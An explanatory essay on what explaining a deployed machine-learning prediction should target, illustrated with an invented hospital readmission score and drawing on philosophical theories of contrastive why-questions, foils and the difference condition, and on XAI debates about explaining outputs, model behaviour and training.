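# What the proper object of explanation is for deployed machine-learning predictions

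## What a deployed prediction is and what explaining one means

A machine-learning prediction is an estimate of something unknown that a computer makes from known information, using a rule derived from past cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) similarly define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value (the output) from known values (the input). A prediction is "deployed" when it concerns a real case after development has ended, as when a hospital estimates which patients going home are likely to come back.

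People who receive a deployed model's predictions, or who have to answer for them, sometimes ask why one came out as it did. They may be asking about that one output, the model's general behavior, the training that produced the model, or the model together with the data it now receives. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these an explanation should address, partly because researchers often developed methods before asking this question. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) keep proposing techniques without clarifying their purpose.

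### Supervised learning

Most research on explaining predictions deals with supervised learning, in which a computer learns from cases whose right answers are already known. The Commission's example is a spam filter. People label emails as "spam" or "not spam", and the system extracts patterns from the labelled emails and uses them to sort new ones.

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides the process into five parts. There is a system in the world, for instance the patients of a hospital. Someone samples a dataset from it, a list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is what one will know when making a prediction and yᵢ is what one wants to predict. A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and computes a function F that turns any input x into a prediction ŷ. The last part is an optimisation procedure, which adjusts the parameters to make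 the loss, a measure of the gap between predictions and true answers, as small as it can. With one common choice of loss, the average squared error, the procedure looks for the F that minimises

(1/n) Σ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

over the n training cases.

A small loss on those cases alone proves little, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce the answers it was trained on and fail on everything else. Developers therefore hold back part of the dataset, the test set, and check the model on it. A model that is accurate on these held-out cases is said to generalise. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has legal names for the different kinds of data, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists. Training data are for fitting the learnable parameters. Validation data are for evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings that fitting does not change.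 Testing data provide an independent check of expected performance before the system goes on the market, and input data are what the system uses to produce an output.

### Learning phase and operation phase

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) separates the learning phase, in which a learning method and training data produce the model, from the operation phase, in which the trained model makes predictions on real-world data. The Commission makes nearly the same distinction between a "building" phase and a "use" phase. If a bank's model flags a payment as suspicious, the question of which factors in the payment led to the flag concerns the operation phase. To explain how the model came to give weight to features that look unimportant, one has to look at the learning phase.

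*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) expresses the same separation in symbols. A training procedure T takes a dataset and some settings chosen in advance, and returns a model f. A prediction procedure P takes f and a new case x, and returns ŷ. An explanation procedure E takes f, x and ŷ, and returns an explanation of that one prediction. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, makes all three procedures deterministic. E does not take the training data as an input, so its explanation can reflect training only through its effect on f.

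A run is one execution of the trained model on one input, with particular software and hardware. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) uses the term "inference event" for a single execution that produces a prediction for a specific patient encounter.

People use the word "algorithm" for both phases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), on how the law can detect discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions, points out that any use of machine learning in these decisions involves two algorithms. The "screener" takes a person's characteristics and reports a prediction. The "trainer" produces the screener and reflects human choices about which past cases to collect, which outcome to predict and which predictors to consider. Someone who calls "the algorithm" unfair may object to how the screener scores applicants or to the past cases given to the trainer, and an auditor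 would check these differently. Less ambiguous terms are *training procedure*, for the learning method together with its training data, and *trained model*, for the resulting fixed function.

That function can change over time. Some systems keep learning in use, so the same input can get a different output a month later. In search and online advertising, training may run constantly, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns that the operators may not store enough to reconstruct the system as it was at a given moment. Hiring, credit and health care more often involve a model that somebody can keep and inspect.

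### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Medical researchers also call it dataset shift or data drift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) lists three forms: covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes; prior shift, where the outcome becomes more or less common; and concept shift, where the same inputs become associated with different outcomes.

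A deployed model's performance can decline over time or in a new setting, even if the patients do not change. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes in models that use health records. Testing on held-out cases offers little protection because those cases normally come from the same source as the training cases. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems whose models nobody altered, and after deployment none of them consistently maintained the performance seen in validation.

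It is not always clear whether distribution shift caused a deployed model's problems. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that distribution shift may have been a reason, because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

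### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and the facts that explain it the *explanans*. Räz uses the standard example of a window that shattered because somebody threw a rock at it. The explanandum is that the window shattered, and the explanans is that a rock hit it.

The explanans also has to be connected to the explanandum. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) reviews four accounts of that connection. In the oldest, the explanandum is deduced from premises that include a law of nature. A statistical variant requires only that the explanans make the explanandum probable. The third account requires a causal process leading up to the event, and the fourth requires a mechanism whose parts and activities produce it. Räz notes that no single theory is generally accepted, though Freiesleben and König observe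 that causal accounts dominate. In those accounts, the explanans has to make a difference to the explanandum. The rock meets this condition if the window would not have broken without it.

An explanandum is a fact, so naming an object, such as a window, does not specify what to explain. We could explain why the window broke last night or why windows on this street keep breaking, and the rock that explains the first fact poorly explains the second. Likewise, a request to explain a prediction is incomplete until someone specifies which fact about the prediction is puzzling.

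For a machine-learning model the candidates are several. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) distinguishes explanations of data, of models and of predictions, and cautions that what holds for one prediction may not hold for other cases. Beaudouin and colleagues speak of "local" explanations, which concern a particular decision, and "global" ones, which concern the functioning of the whole. Freiesleben and König mention a further confusion, between explaining the model and explaining the real-world phenomenon that it models. Together with performance after deployment, this gives five candidate objects:

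- **A single output:** this input received this prediction.
- **The model's general behaviour:** the trained model turns inputs into predictions in such and such a way.
- **The training:** this training procedure produced this model.
- **Performance in use:** the model does this well, or this badly, on the data it now meets.
- **The part of the world it predicts:** events of the predicted kind happen for these reasons.

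### A worked example: the readmission score

Hospitals use readmission scores to find patients who are likely to return soon after discharge. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* describes a system that computes the score automatically from the electronic record, so that staff can use it to recommend patients for prevention programmes. The following score is invented, and small enough to check by hand:

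f = 5 + 2a + 10e

Here a is the number of earlier admissions, and e is 1 if the stay is recorded as an emergency and 0 otherwise. A higher score means a higher predicted risk. Because the formula only adds and multiplies by constants, putting the average inputs into it gives the average score.

| | Average a | Average e | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 0.2 | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
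| New hospital | 2 | 0.7 | 5 + 4 + 7 = 16 |

In the training data, one stay in five is recorded as an emergency. At the new hospital, seven in ten are, because new software there ticks the emergency box by default. One patient at this hospital has two earlier admissions. The patient's stay was not an emergency, but the box was ticked, so a = 2 and e = 1. The score is 19. With a correct record, e would be 0 and the score would be 9.

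Record-keeping software does affect numbers of this kind. *The influence of the type and design of the anesthesia record* (Marian, Bayman and colleagues, 2016) compared a year of paper anaesthesia records at the University of Iowa with a year of electronic ones. The share of surgical patients marked as emergencies rose from 8.3% to 11.8%, while the share of emergencies in the separate booking system barely changed, from 12.6% to 12.9%. The share of records grading the patient's general health in the two healthiest classes also rose, from 54.9% to 61.0%, then fell to 53.3% after the hospital redesigned the screens to make the grade easier to see and enter. That reversal is good evidence that the design of the record affected the grades. The evidence is weaker for the emergency mark, and the electronic figure was closer to the booking system's than the paper figure had been. In the invented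 hospital, by contrast, the software makes the record less accurate.

Suppose now that a doctor on the ward looks at the patient's score and asks: why 19?

If the doctor is asking about this one output, the answer is arithmetic. The score starts at 5 and gains 4 for two earlier admissions and 10 for the recorded emergency. If the doctor also wants to know how the emergency got into the record, the answer should include the software's default setting.

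An answer about the model's general behaviour would give the formula: every patient starts at 5, each earlier admission adds 2, and a recorded emergency adds 10. Anyone recorded as having two earlier admissions and an emergency gets 19, whether or not the record is true, so this answer would not reveal that the box was wrong. Räz remarks that a full description of a model's behaviour entails each particular output, and that one can give such a description for a linear model with few variables. For more complex functions, people may have to settle for approximations.

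The doctor may instead ask why an emergency has a weight of 10, as much as five earlier admissions. This question is about training, so the answer has to come from the past cases and the fitting method. Something in those records made 10 the weight that kept the loss small. The answer would be the same for every patient.

Perhaps the doctor noticed the 19 because scores all over the ward have looked high lately. The fact to explain is then that the model's scores average 16 in use rather than 9. Of the 7 extra points, 2 come from patients having more earlier admissions and 5 from the larger share of recorded emergencies. One would need to know which patients came back, not just their scores, to tell whether the model also predicts worse in the new hospital.

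Or the doctor wants to know why this patient is likely to be readmitted, which is a question about the patient's illness and circumstances at home. The formula is little help here because it has only two inputs, and one of them is false. The question may also wrongly assume that the patient is likely to be readmitted, since a correct record would give a score of 9, exactly the average in the training data.

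The question "why 19?" is ambiguous between these readings. Räz observes that, without further detail, such a question is in principle about the entire history leading to the prediction. Reciting that history, with all the training data and every parameter, would not help, because nobody could take it in. An asker can narrow the question by saying what they would have expected instead of 19, but the answer may still draw on facts about something other than the object they are asking about. Räz therefore classifies explanations both by the part of machine learning they explain and by the part they use to explain it. A patient who cares only about their own score may still need to hear how the model was built, and the software's default tick helps explain both one patient's 19 and the ward's average of 16.

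## Stating the question: what happened, and what was expected instead

A doctor who asks "why 19?" usually has another score in mind. Suppose the doctor expected 9 because the patient has two earlier admissions and came in for a planned stay. The complete question is "why 19 rather than 9?" Philosophers call the alternative the *foil*, and a question that names or implies one is a *contrastive question*.

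The foil helps to decide which cause to mention. The recorded emergency and the two earlier admissions both contributed to the patient's score of 19. If the doctor expected 9, the answer is the recorded emergency, because the patient would have scored 9 without it. A colleague who had overlooked the earlier admissions might have expected 15, the score for a recorded emergency and no earlier admissions. For the colleague, the answer is the two earlier admissions, since the expected 15 already includes the emergency.

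### Why-questions and contrast classes

In the 1960s, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger took "why P?" to ask about a single statement, P. The question presupposes that P is true, so if P is false, the right response is to correct the asker.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Scientific Image* that one statement can give rise to several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he did not hand it back, but not why he chose an apple.

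In van Fraassen's account, a why-question Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩ has three parts. The *topic*, P, is the fact to explain. The *contrast class*, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The *relevance relation*, R, specifies what kind of reason the asker wants. Someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is a reason of the kind specified by R.

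The choice of contrast class can determine whether a question has an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only some of them do. In van Fraassen's example, a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if somebody asks why he has paresis just after learning that every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, the contrast is with the other members, and the question has no answer.

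The relevance relation explains why a true answer can still fail to tell people what they wanted to know. A father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The father probably wanted to hear that they were expecting visitors. If they were rewiring the house, though, his son's answer might be what he needed.

In the doctor's question, the topic is that the patient's score is 19, and the contrast class is {19, 9}. The relevance relation determines whether the answer should cite the recorded emergency or the software that entered it in the record.

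A question may also need correcting. According to van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if the people discussing it accept that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and if nothing they accept rules out every possible answer. "Why did the model disregard the fact that the stay was planned?" fails this test because the model never received that fact. An answer describing how the model weighs planned stays would leave the doctor with a false belief about what went wrong.

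As Räz recounts, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this theory places so few limits on R that almost anything could count as an explanation in some context. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) also criticises the view that the truth of an explanation depends on relevance and contrast supplied by the context. Räz's position is more moderate. The asker may choose the question, but someone who asks which similar inputs would have changed a prediction needs facts about where the trained model's predictions change. In the doctor's case, the emergency adds 10 points whether or not the doctor chooses 9 as the foil.

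In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) turn van Fraassen's theory into advice for designers. Researchers usually start from a familiar form of explanation, such as a decision tree. Naik and Turán propose first finding out from the user what kind of reason is wanted (van Fraassen's R), then designing a method that gives reasons of that kind. A chemist whose model classifies molecules may want to see which part of the molecule is responsible, while a forensic investigator may want an argument. For simplicity, they reduce the contrast to "why this output and not something else", and they note that it may be difficult to get a more specific foil from a user.

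### The Difference Condition

Van Fraassen's scheme specifies a question without saying which cause would answer it. Lipton addresses that problem in *Making a Difference* with the example of a famine in India. A peasant might attribute the famine to drought, while a World Health Organization official might attribute it to the government's failure to store food. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of stores may explain why there was one in India and not in other countries.

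On one simple theory, we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then pointing out that it excluded the foil. Lipton rejects this because many facts do not exclude their foils. For example, we can explain why Smith and not Jones has paresis by saying that only Smith had syphilis, although Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from having it too.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different test, in which an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test but would no longer explain his choice.

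Lipton instead proposes the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no corresponding event among those that led to Q not happening. The Monash invitation qualifies only if there was no Oxford invitation. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not.

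Naming the expected alternative can make a prediction easier to explain. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If we know only that the creature in a picture has four wings, we cannot fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, because the other features matter too. But we can explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, because a fly has two wings. Having six legs would not explain this, because flies also have six.

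Temple (1988) argues in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that the contrastive and traditional readings of a why-question, properly understood, are equivalent, so "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?" The bee example, which Miller adapts from Lipton, is a counterexample. Explaining both "bee" and "not fly" would require all the causes of each, yet the number of wings was enough to explain "bee rather than fly". Not having to give all the causes is a practical advantage when a model has thousands of inputs, whichever reading is logically correct.

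Lipton admits that the Difference Condition is incomplete. He does not define a "corresponding" event, or say what to do when several differences work together or against each other. The condition also works best when there are two real cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell.

The doctor's question has the same difficulty, since it involves no second patient. Lipton suggests that another case is often only a substitute for the comparison we would really like to make, between the same case as it is and as it might have been. Nobody can make that comparison for Smith, but a technician can make it for a trained model by copying the patient's record, clearing the emergency box and running the model again, which will give a score of 9. This shows what the model would have done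 with a different record, but not what would have had to happen on the ward for the record to be different.

Specific foils also make this test manageable. Lipton points out that "why E rather than not E?" involves the awkward question of what would have been different beforehand if E had not happened. If the score had not been 19, the number of admissions, the box, or both might have been different. A foil of 9 leaves one possibility, because 5 + 2a + 10e = 9 only when a = 2 and e = 0. A foil of 15 leaves two: no earlier admissions with an emergency, or five without one. The first requires changing only one entry in the patient's record, which is a reason to prefer it, but the foil alone does not rule out the second.

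### Hypothetical foils and actual cases

Miller distinguishes two forms of contrastive question. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not happen. "Why P here but Q there?" compares two things that both happened. With M for a model and u for its input, he writes them roughly as follows:

- Why did M give P for u, rather than Q?
- Why did M give P for u, but M′ give Q for u′?

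The question "why 19 rather than 9?" has the hypothetical form. If the patient in the next bed also has two earlier admissions and came in for a planned stay, but scores 9, the doctor can ask "why 19 here but 9 there?" The answer has to fit the other patient's actual record, so finding some change that would have produced a 9 is no longer enough.

In a comparison between actual cases, the model can vary too. If the hospital updated its model on Monday and the same record now receives a different score, then u and u′ are the same but M and M′ differ. The explanation has to come from the update, because the patient's record did not change.

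Someone may also ask why two actual cases have the *same* result. Suppose another patient with two earlier admissions really did arrive as an emergency and also scores 19. A nurse might reasonably expect the two patients' scores to differ. They are the same because the model receives only the tick, with no information about who or what put it there. Miller accepts questions of this kind, so he does not require the two outcomes in an actual comparison to be incompatible.

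In the hypothetical form, by contrast, fact and foil must exclude each other, and the foil must be something the model could produce. "Why 19 rather than 20?" fails the second condition because the readmission formula adds even numbers to 5, so every score is odd. In such a case, Miller advises saying that the foil is impossible instead of looking for a difference that prevented it.

Miller's definitions assume that the explainer already knows the relevant causes and only has to select among them. That is true of the readmission formula. When nobody understands a model's workings well, stating the foil tells the explainer what to look for, but the explainer still has to find it.

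### How a broken expectation leads to a question

People often leave the foil unstated because they have not noticed that they have one. Bromberger's theory helps to find it because it starts with a general rule that usually works and a case in which the rule fails. French nouns generally form their plural by adding *s*, so one would expect the plural of *cheval* (horse) to be *chevals*, but it is *chevaux*. The explanation is that *cheval* ends in *al*, and all but a few nouns with that ending are exceptions to the rule.

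Bromberger calls a rule together with its exceptions an *abnormic law*. A correct answer to a why-question names the exception that applies. One can deduce what happened from the rule with this exception included, whereas the general rule alone would imply the outcome the asker wrongly expected. Bromberger's definition of a correct answer therefore includes the expected outcome, although he did not write his why-questions in the form "P rather than Q".

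The doctor's rule might be that patients with two earlier admissions and a planned stay score 9. The rule fails if the emergency box is ticked, or if someone has typed 7 instead of 2 for the number of earlier admissions, which gives 5 + 14 = 19 even with the box clear. Either exception would explain a score of 19, so one has to check the record to see which occurred. If neither did, the list of exceptions is incomplete.

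Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, describes explanation in terms of how strongly a person would have expected the fact, rather than starting with a definite rule. On this account, an explanation has to make the fact less surprising by non-trivially raising its "belief value", which is roughly its probability given what the person knows.

The problem is that the doctor can already see the 19 on the screen and no longer needs to estimate its probability. Van Fraassen faces the same problem when judging how good an answer is. He solves it by using only part of what the person knows, leaving out anything that implies the fact, but he concedes that neither he nor other theorists can say much about how to select that part.

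Without having seen the screen, the doctor would have considered a 19 almost impossible. Learning that the box was ticked makes it certain. A technician who knows about the software would have been less surprised. If the new hospital's seven-in-ten share of recorded emergencies also holds for patients with two earlier admissions, the technician would have given a 19 a probability of 0.7. Learning about the box raises this to 1, so the technician learns something, but much less than the doctor does.

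A fact can make an outcome less surprising without explaining it. If the hospital puts everyone with a high score on a list, learning that the patient is on the list makes a score of 19 more probable, but being on the list is a result of the score and cannot explain it. In a similar example from van Fraassen, a falling barometer makes a storm more likely without explaining it. We still need something like Lipton's requirement that the answer cite a cause.

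Research on when people ask for explanations broadly supports the connection with expectations. Miller surveyed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and considered perhaps the most important finding to be that explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports, based on this and other research, that seeing an event as abnormal affects when people ask why a normal event did not occur instead. An event can also seem abnormal because it breaks a social or ethical norm.

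Some of this research concerns computer systems. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Gregor and Benbasat, who concluded in 1999 that users ask for explanations when they notice an anomaly. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a 2009 study in which Lim and Dey found that the more inappropriate an application's behaviour seemed, the more users wanted to know why it had not done something else. Miller cites a study in which users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly looked for information about contrast cases.

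These results are stronger evidence about when people ask for explanations than about which explanations help them. Mittelstadt and colleagues report the direction of the findings but not sample sizes or effect sizes, and a user who asks "why not?" may still not benefit from the answer. They also report that people judge normal behaviour to be more explainable than abnormal behaviour, which is compatible with the results above if people mostly ask when they cannot supply an explanation themselves. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, similarly treat surprise as a sense of how hard something is to explain.

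If people ask mainly about surprises, they will miss errors that look normal. A doctor who wrongly believed that the patient had arrived as an emergency would have expected 19 and asked nothing. Staff who have worked with the new software for a year may no longer find high scores odd. A lack of questions is therefore poor evidence that a model or its inputs are correct.

### Four sources of expectation

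An expectation about a model can come from the user's own judgement, the model's record in testing, a specification or norm, or a similar case. It helps to ask which, because people who expected the same outcome for different reasons can need different answers.

Adding three details to the example shows this. During testing, staff ticked the emergency box by hand, and only for real emergencies. The hospital's specification requires the model to use only entries that staff have confirmed. The patient in the next bed, who has the same history, scores 9 because a nurse noticed the false tick and removed it.

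| Source of expectation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's judgement | Why 19 rather than the 9 I expected for a planned stay? | The record shows an emergency, which adds 10 points. |
| The record in testing | Why 19, when patients like this one scored 9 in testing? | Staff ticked the box in testing, but here the software ticks it by default. |
| A specification | Why 19, when an unconfirmed emergency should not count? | Nobody built a check that keeps unconfirmed entries from reaching the model. |
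| A similar case | Why 19 here but 9 in the next bed? | A nurse corrected the other patient's record but not this one. |

In every row, the expected score is 9 and the ticked box is part of the explanation. The box fully answers only the doctor's question, because the doctor did not know about it. The people asking the other questions may already know about the box and want to know why it is ticked here, why the tick counted, or why the other patient's tick is gone. They would also act differently, by correcting the record, changing the software's default, adding a check, or looking for other records that nobody has corrected.

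Before explaining why an expectation failed, one should check that there was good reason to hold it. The doctor may have misjudged the patient. The test cases may not have included patients like this one. The specification may be out of date. The patient in the next bed may differ from this one in a way that the model uses and the doctor has not noticed.

Unlike the other sources, a specification states what *should* happen, whether or not anybody predicts that it will. Someone who asks why a model broke a rule may therefore want a justification as well as an explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe Biran and McKeown's distinction between asking how a system arrived at a prediction and asking why we should believe the prediction is correct. The missing check explains how the system arrived at the 19, but it is also a reason to doubt that score.

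Expectations can also concern more than one prediction. An average score can serve as a foil once somebody has decided whose scores to average. A model may also be less accurate than it was in testing, which nobody can detect from a single score.

Someone asked to explain a prediction can first find out what the asker expected and why. They can then check that the prediction is what the asker thinks it is, and that the model could have produced the one the asker expected. It also helps to know what the asker would do with the answer, since that often shows what kind of reason they want. The doctor might say, "I expected 9 because this was a planned stay, and I need to know whether to trust the score," which is much easier to answer than "why 19?"

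### Whether every explanation needs a foil

Räz agrees that foils are useful but rejects Miller's suggestion that all explanations are contrastive. One of his counterexamples is the question "which input led to this prediction?" It has no foil and is not a why-question, but its answer is at least a partial explanation because the input helped to determine the prediction.

The readmission score illustrates his point. If the doctor asked which input led to the 19, a technician would cite two earlier admissions and an emergency, and the doctor would see at once that the emergency was recorded in error. The doctor would not need a foil to ask the question. One could count the doctor's silent comparison of the record with the patient's real stay as a contrast, but the doctor could make that comparison only after hearing the answer.

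Räz also warns that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. Suppose a model rejects an applicant, who then asks which small changes to their data would have led to acceptance. This question treats the model as fixed, but perhaps the organisation should have used a different one. Räz mentions Cynthia Rudin's argument that models too complex to understand sometimes predict no better than simpler, understandable ones. If so, the choice of model may itself be a ground for challenging the decision, and the applicant would not learn this from a list of changes to their data.

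The same thing could happen with "why 19 rather than 9?" The correct answer points to one tick in one record and does not prompt anyone to ask why the hospital uses a model that gives a single box so much weight.

Defenders of contrast can reply that an open question is several contrastive questions in one. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* makes the related point that even a plain "why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased as a contrast with no apparent change in meaning. For the patient, one could ask why the score is 19 rather than 9, why an emergency has a weight of 10 rather than 5, and why the hospital chose this model rather than one that does not use the emergency box. Räz himself recommends contrasts between models and between datasets as well as between inputs. On this reply, the foil was poorly chosen, and another foil would make the choice of model part of the question again.

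Foils can expose causes that a plain answer leaves out. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a loan applicant whom a system rejects, supposedly because the applicant's employment contract is too short. The system would have rejected this person anyway because of their ethnicity. If the applicant asks "why did you reject me rather than accept me?", the contract cannot be the whole answer, because a longer contract would not have led to acceptance. The explainer must mention ethnicity too. Finding out why ethnicity mattered takes a further question about training, which in McDonnell's example used a biased set of past cases.

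A mathematical result also supports the reply. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a "why" explanation as a smallest set of input values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that no value can be left out. A "why not" explanation is a smallest set of inputs that one could change to get a different prediction while keeping the rest as they are.

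The patient's score has two "why not" explanations, {a} and {e}, because changing either input alone changes the score. It has one "why" explanation, {a, e}, because neither value alone guarantees a score of 19. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every "why" explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one member with each "why not" explanation, and vice versa. Someone with a complete list of the "why not" explanations could therefore work out every "why" explanation.

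However, the theorem holds only for one prediction by one fixed model, and only for the contrast with *any* other prediction. The researchers describe a separate procedure for a particular foil, such as 9. The contrasts in their theorem are all changes to the input, so even a complete list would include no contrast between this model and another, which is the kind that worries Räz.

The list can also be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all the explanations for predictions on six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. The average number of "why not" explanations per case ranged from 2 on one dataset to about 67 on another. They were short, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 inputs each. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may find such explanations easier to interpret, but that may not hold when there are 67 to read.

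In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one picture of a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to change the prediction. The program that generated the fake digits sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on them. The contrasts showed which pixels mattered, but the researchers had to know how the fake digits were made to understand why.

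The reply therefore works for questions about how a known model's output depends on its inputs, where one can list and test the alternatives. It works less well when the asker doesn't know the alternatives. A patient who doesn't know that the hospital could have bought a different model will not ask why it bought this one. Nobody can complete the list for the patient either, since Räz sees no limit to the aspects of machine learning that one might question, including the fact that anyone makes such decisions at all. It makes sense, then, to tell people which model produced the score and what information it received before asking them for a foil.

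## Choosing what to explain: one output, the model's general behaviour, or its training

Once the doctor has said what score they expected, the technician still has to decide what to explain. The patient's score of 19 is one output of a formula that the hospital applies to every patient, and the formula came from a training procedure. Some writers think an explanation should address the output, while others prefer the model's general behaviour or its training.

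### One output

The case for explaining a single output starts from why people want explanations. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a decision requires an explanation, not the process that reached it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother, because she has hurt him, but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to demand that children in general be explicable. Similarly, a rejected loan application requires an explanation and a move in a game of Go does not, even if similar software produced both.

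For Robbins, an explanation should enable someone to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a result, and that person needs to know which considerations led to it. Google's image software once labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Robbins doubts that anyone would have been satisfied to hear that features of the picture correlated with training pictures of gorillas, because people wanted to know which features of this picture led to the label. A good track record does not explain a particular result either. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient, a nurse who asks why will not accept "the best surgeon decided to" as an explanation.

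Many existing methods fit this view. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to its classification.

Robbins also objects that to judge whether the model used acceptable considerations, we must already know which ones are acceptable, and then we could write the rules ourselves and do without machine learning. This overstates the problem, because a doctor can recognise a false emergency tick as a bad reason for a high score without being able to list and weigh all the good reasons.

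The argument about decisions is more convincing, but it mainly shows which results need explaining, not that an explanation may contain only facts about that result. Robbins also accepts that some systems need no explanations and should be judged on accuracy. One such system, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. A model's accuracy is measured over many cases, so even on this view people sometimes need to know about more than one output.

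### The model's general behaviour

A single output can look unremarkable while the pattern behind it is dangerous. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, describes a neural network trained to help prioritise pneumonia patients. The network predicted deaths better than its competitors, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the network to allocate intensive care could have withheld it from the people who needed it most. One asthmatic patient's low score might not have worried anyone, since other facts in the record could have accounted for it.

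Explaining a model's general behaviour also raises a philosophical problem. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez (2024) argues that the standard theories of scientific explanation do not carry over to neural networks. According to Páez, one can try to explain either a specific prediction or the whole function that the trained model computes. The standard theories explain individual facts and events, but a function covers infinitely many input-output pairs, which makes it more like a law of nature. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper began the modern debate, limited their theory to particular events because they could not solve the problem of explaining laws. Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

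Páez proposes aiming for understanding instead, which people show by using what they know, for instance to work out what would happen if something were different. Someone who knows the readmission formula can work out that one more previous admission would raise the patient's score from 19 to 21, and that nobody can score less than 5. Knowing only that the emergency added 10 points to this score isn't enough to work out either.

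When a model is too complex to understand, researchers often replace it with a *surrogate*, a simpler model that gives approximately the same outputs. Using the surrogate to explain a particular patient's prediction may give a false explanation. Suppose a surrogate for the readmission score assumes that everyone has had one earlier admission, the training average, so its formula is 7 + 10e. Its average output on the training data is 9, which matches the original model's, but it gives the patient 17 instead of 19. Páez cites Cynthia Rudin's observation that a surrogate with no such errors would be the original model.

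A surrogate may produce the same outputs as the original model but compute them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that an explanation of a neural network should show how it generalises from its training data to new cases. They require the explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By this standard, a table listing a model's score for every patient would not explain how the model calculates those scores by adding and multiplying.

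### The training that produced the model

A model's tendencies come from how it was made, so an explanation that covers only the trained model can't account for them. For example, neither the patient's record nor the formula explains why an emergency adds 10 points.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) make this case for the science of AI as a whole. They grant that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input can be useful, for example when a company has to comply with regulations. But they consider "why did the model develop this behavior?" a more scientific question, because an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces.

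Biderman and colleagues also discuss Google's mislabelled photographs, which Robbins used to argue for explaining the single output. Google stopped its software from recognising primates, and more than a decade after the incident the software still could not recognise gorillas. Biderman and colleagues see this as a typical result of suppressing a bad output without finding its cause. In another example, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI, its developer, secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

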